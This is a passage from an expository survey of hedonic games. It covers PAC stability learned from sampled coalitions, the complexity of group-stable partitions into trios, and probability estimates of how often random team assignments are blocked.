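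The model also assumes that Ana's value for Ben is independent of Chloe's value for him, so nobody is generally a good teammate. In Hssaine and Banerjee's model, by contrast, everyone agrees about who is likely to have high ability. Real groups are probably somewhere in between.

Other researchers use random games to study total payoffs. In the worst case, it is hard to find a partition of an additive game whose total payoff is close to the highest possible. *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2025) shows that much better approximations are possible with high probability in two random models where players mainly want to avoid enemies. It suggests studying Bullinger and Kraiczy's random games next.

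### When preferences are known only from samples

An organiser may have nothing more than a record of some past teams and how much their members liked them. Sliwinski and Zick, in *Learning Hedonic Games*, define a version of core stability for this situation. Suppose the coalitions in the record come independently from some probability distribution D. A partition π is ε-PAC stable if

Pr(a coalition drawn from D blocks π) < ε.

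PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard kind of guarantee in machine learning. An algorithm PAC stabilises a class of games if, for every game in the class and every D, it has probability at least 1 − δ of either finding such a partition or correctly reporting that the core is empty. The number of samples it needs must also grow at most polynomially in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Estimating everyone's preferences from the record and then computing a core partition for the estimates may not work. The estimates are reliable only for coalitions like those in the record, and the computed partition may contain very different ones. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (2018) adds that some preferences cannot be learned this way, and that a core partition of the estimated game may be too hard to compute.

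The five-player round table shows why additive games can't be PAC stabilised. Suppose D picks each of the five pairs of neighbours with probability 1/5. The record then shows only how much neighbours value each other. If non-neighbours value each other at −4, every partition is blocked by some pair of neighbours, so the core is empty. If they value each other at 0 or more, the partition that puts all five together is in the core. The record is the same in both cases, so any answer an algorithm gives will be wrong in one of them.

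| Class of games | Can preferences be learned from samples? | Can the class be PAC stabilised? |
|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | yes | no |
| Fractional (average value) | yes | no |
| Players judge a group by its worst member | yes | no |
| Players judge a group by its best member | yes | yes |
| Top responsive | no | yes |

In top responsive games, players judge a coalition by the best sub-group it contains for them. If adding members to a coalition doesn't change their best sub-group, they prefer the coalition without the extra members. The algorithm estimates each player's best sub-group from the samples that player liked most. It then finds a smallest set of players that contains the best sub-groups of all its members, removes those players and repeats. Both positive results in the right-hand column assume that one can tell from the reported utilities whether two coalitions have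 the same best sub-group.

Sliwinski and Zick's algorithm uses far more samples than an organiser is likely to have. For ten players and ε = δ = 0.1, their formula gives 2.2 million samples, although ten players can form only 1,023 coalitions. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) proves that the number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to the number of players. It is enough to find a partition that no sampled coalition blocks, provided there is a fast way to find one.

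Bullinger and Kraiczy also describe a 2023 paper by Fioravanti, Flammini and others, whose algorithms for two other classes of games find partitions that groups are unlikely to block. These algorithms don't guarantee that all players are at least as well off as they would be alone.

### What carries over to teams of a fixed size

These questions arise for group stability only when team sizes are fixed, and the results about single moves don't apply in that case. A computer can quickly check every replacement whatever the team size, so deciding whether an additive game has a group stable partition is in NP. This problem can't be as hard as the general core problem unless the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy coincide.

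For pairs, there is a fast way to decide whether a stable partition exists, provided nobody is indifferent between two partners. For trios with additive preferences, McKay, Cseh and Manlove work out when the problem becomes hard in *Envy-freeness in 3D Hedonic Games*.

| Values players give each other | Does a group stable partition always exist? | Is the core restricted to trios always non-empty? |
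|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, symmetric | yes | yes |
| 0 or 1 | yes | no |
| 0, 1 or 2 | no, and NP-complete to decide | no |
| 0 to 6, symmetric | no, and NP-complete to decide | no |

When values are 0 or 1 but not symmetric, considering only replacements guarantees that a group stable partition exists, and a fast algorithm finds one. This holds even in games where every partition has some trio that would block it.

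The proof for symmetric values resembles Ballester's, but the puzzle is to divide a network's points into triangles. Each point becomes a player, who values neighbours in the network at 3 and other points at 2. The game also has four helpers and 11 players who have no group stable partition on their own. In every group stable partition, two of the helpers form a trio with one of the 11. Those helpers value every point player at 3 and the 11 at 0, and each point player would get 6 from joining them. A point player who gets less than 6 would therefore replace the one from the 11. A point player gets 6 from two other point players only if both are neighbours, so the partition is stable only if the points divide into triangles.

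Those 11 players and one of the helpers form a 12-player game with no group stable partition into trios. Ten of them sit at a round table. Going around the table, neighbours value each other alternately at 4 and 5. Players two seats apart value each other at 6 if their seat numbers are even and 3 if they are odd, players three or four seats apart at 1, and players opposite each other at 3. The eleventh player and each of the ten value each other at 2, and the twelfth, modelled on Bogomolnaia and Jackson's undesired guest, is worth 0 to everyone. McKay, Cseh and Manlove found the game with a computer search. They say it is hard to explain intuitively why it has no such partition, and they don't know whether a smaller example exists.

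These hard cases don't affect Hssaine and Banerjee's model of teams without a planned announcement, where sorting people by their probability of being able is enough to find a stable partition. A computer can sort a million people in about a second.

How often group stable partitions into trios exist in random games is an open question, which McKay, Cseh and Manlove suggest studying. Some cases are easy to calculate, such as four players who must form pairs, with all rankings equally likely. No stable pairing exists exactly when three of the players form a cycle of favourites and all rank the fourth last. There are four choices for the fourth player and two directions for the cycle, and each of the three has the required ranking with probability 1/6, so the chance that no stable pairing exists is 4 × 2 × (1/6)³ = 1/27, or about 4%.

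Group stability is much easier to achieve when teams are large. Suppose we assign 100 people to teams of 20 without looking at their preferences, and their values for each other are independent draws from any continuous distribution. For any one replacement, each of the 19 remaining members prefers the newcomer with probability 1/2, and the newcomer prefers the new team with the same probability, so all 20 agree with probability 1/2²⁰. There are 8,000 possible replacements, so the expected number that all 20 would accept is 8,000/2²⁰, or about 0.008. The assignment is therefore group stable more than 99% of the time.

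The same calculation over all possible new teams of 20 gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ blocking coalitions on average. So in large teams with independent preferences, almost any assignment is group stable, and its stability is very weak evidence that people are happy with it. With 30 people in teams of three, an arbitrary assignment has about 101 acceptable replacements on average, so a group stable assignment, if one exists, takes some searching to find.

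PAC stability doesn't settle whether a partition into small teams is group stable either. Suppose 30 students are split into teams of three, and D picks each possible trio with equal probability. A partition that is ε-PAC stable with ε = 5% can have up to 202 blocking trios, and it isn't group stable if even one of them is formed by replacing one member of a team. Conversely, a group stable partition could be blocked by every trio with members from three different teams, and these make up 80% of all possible trios.
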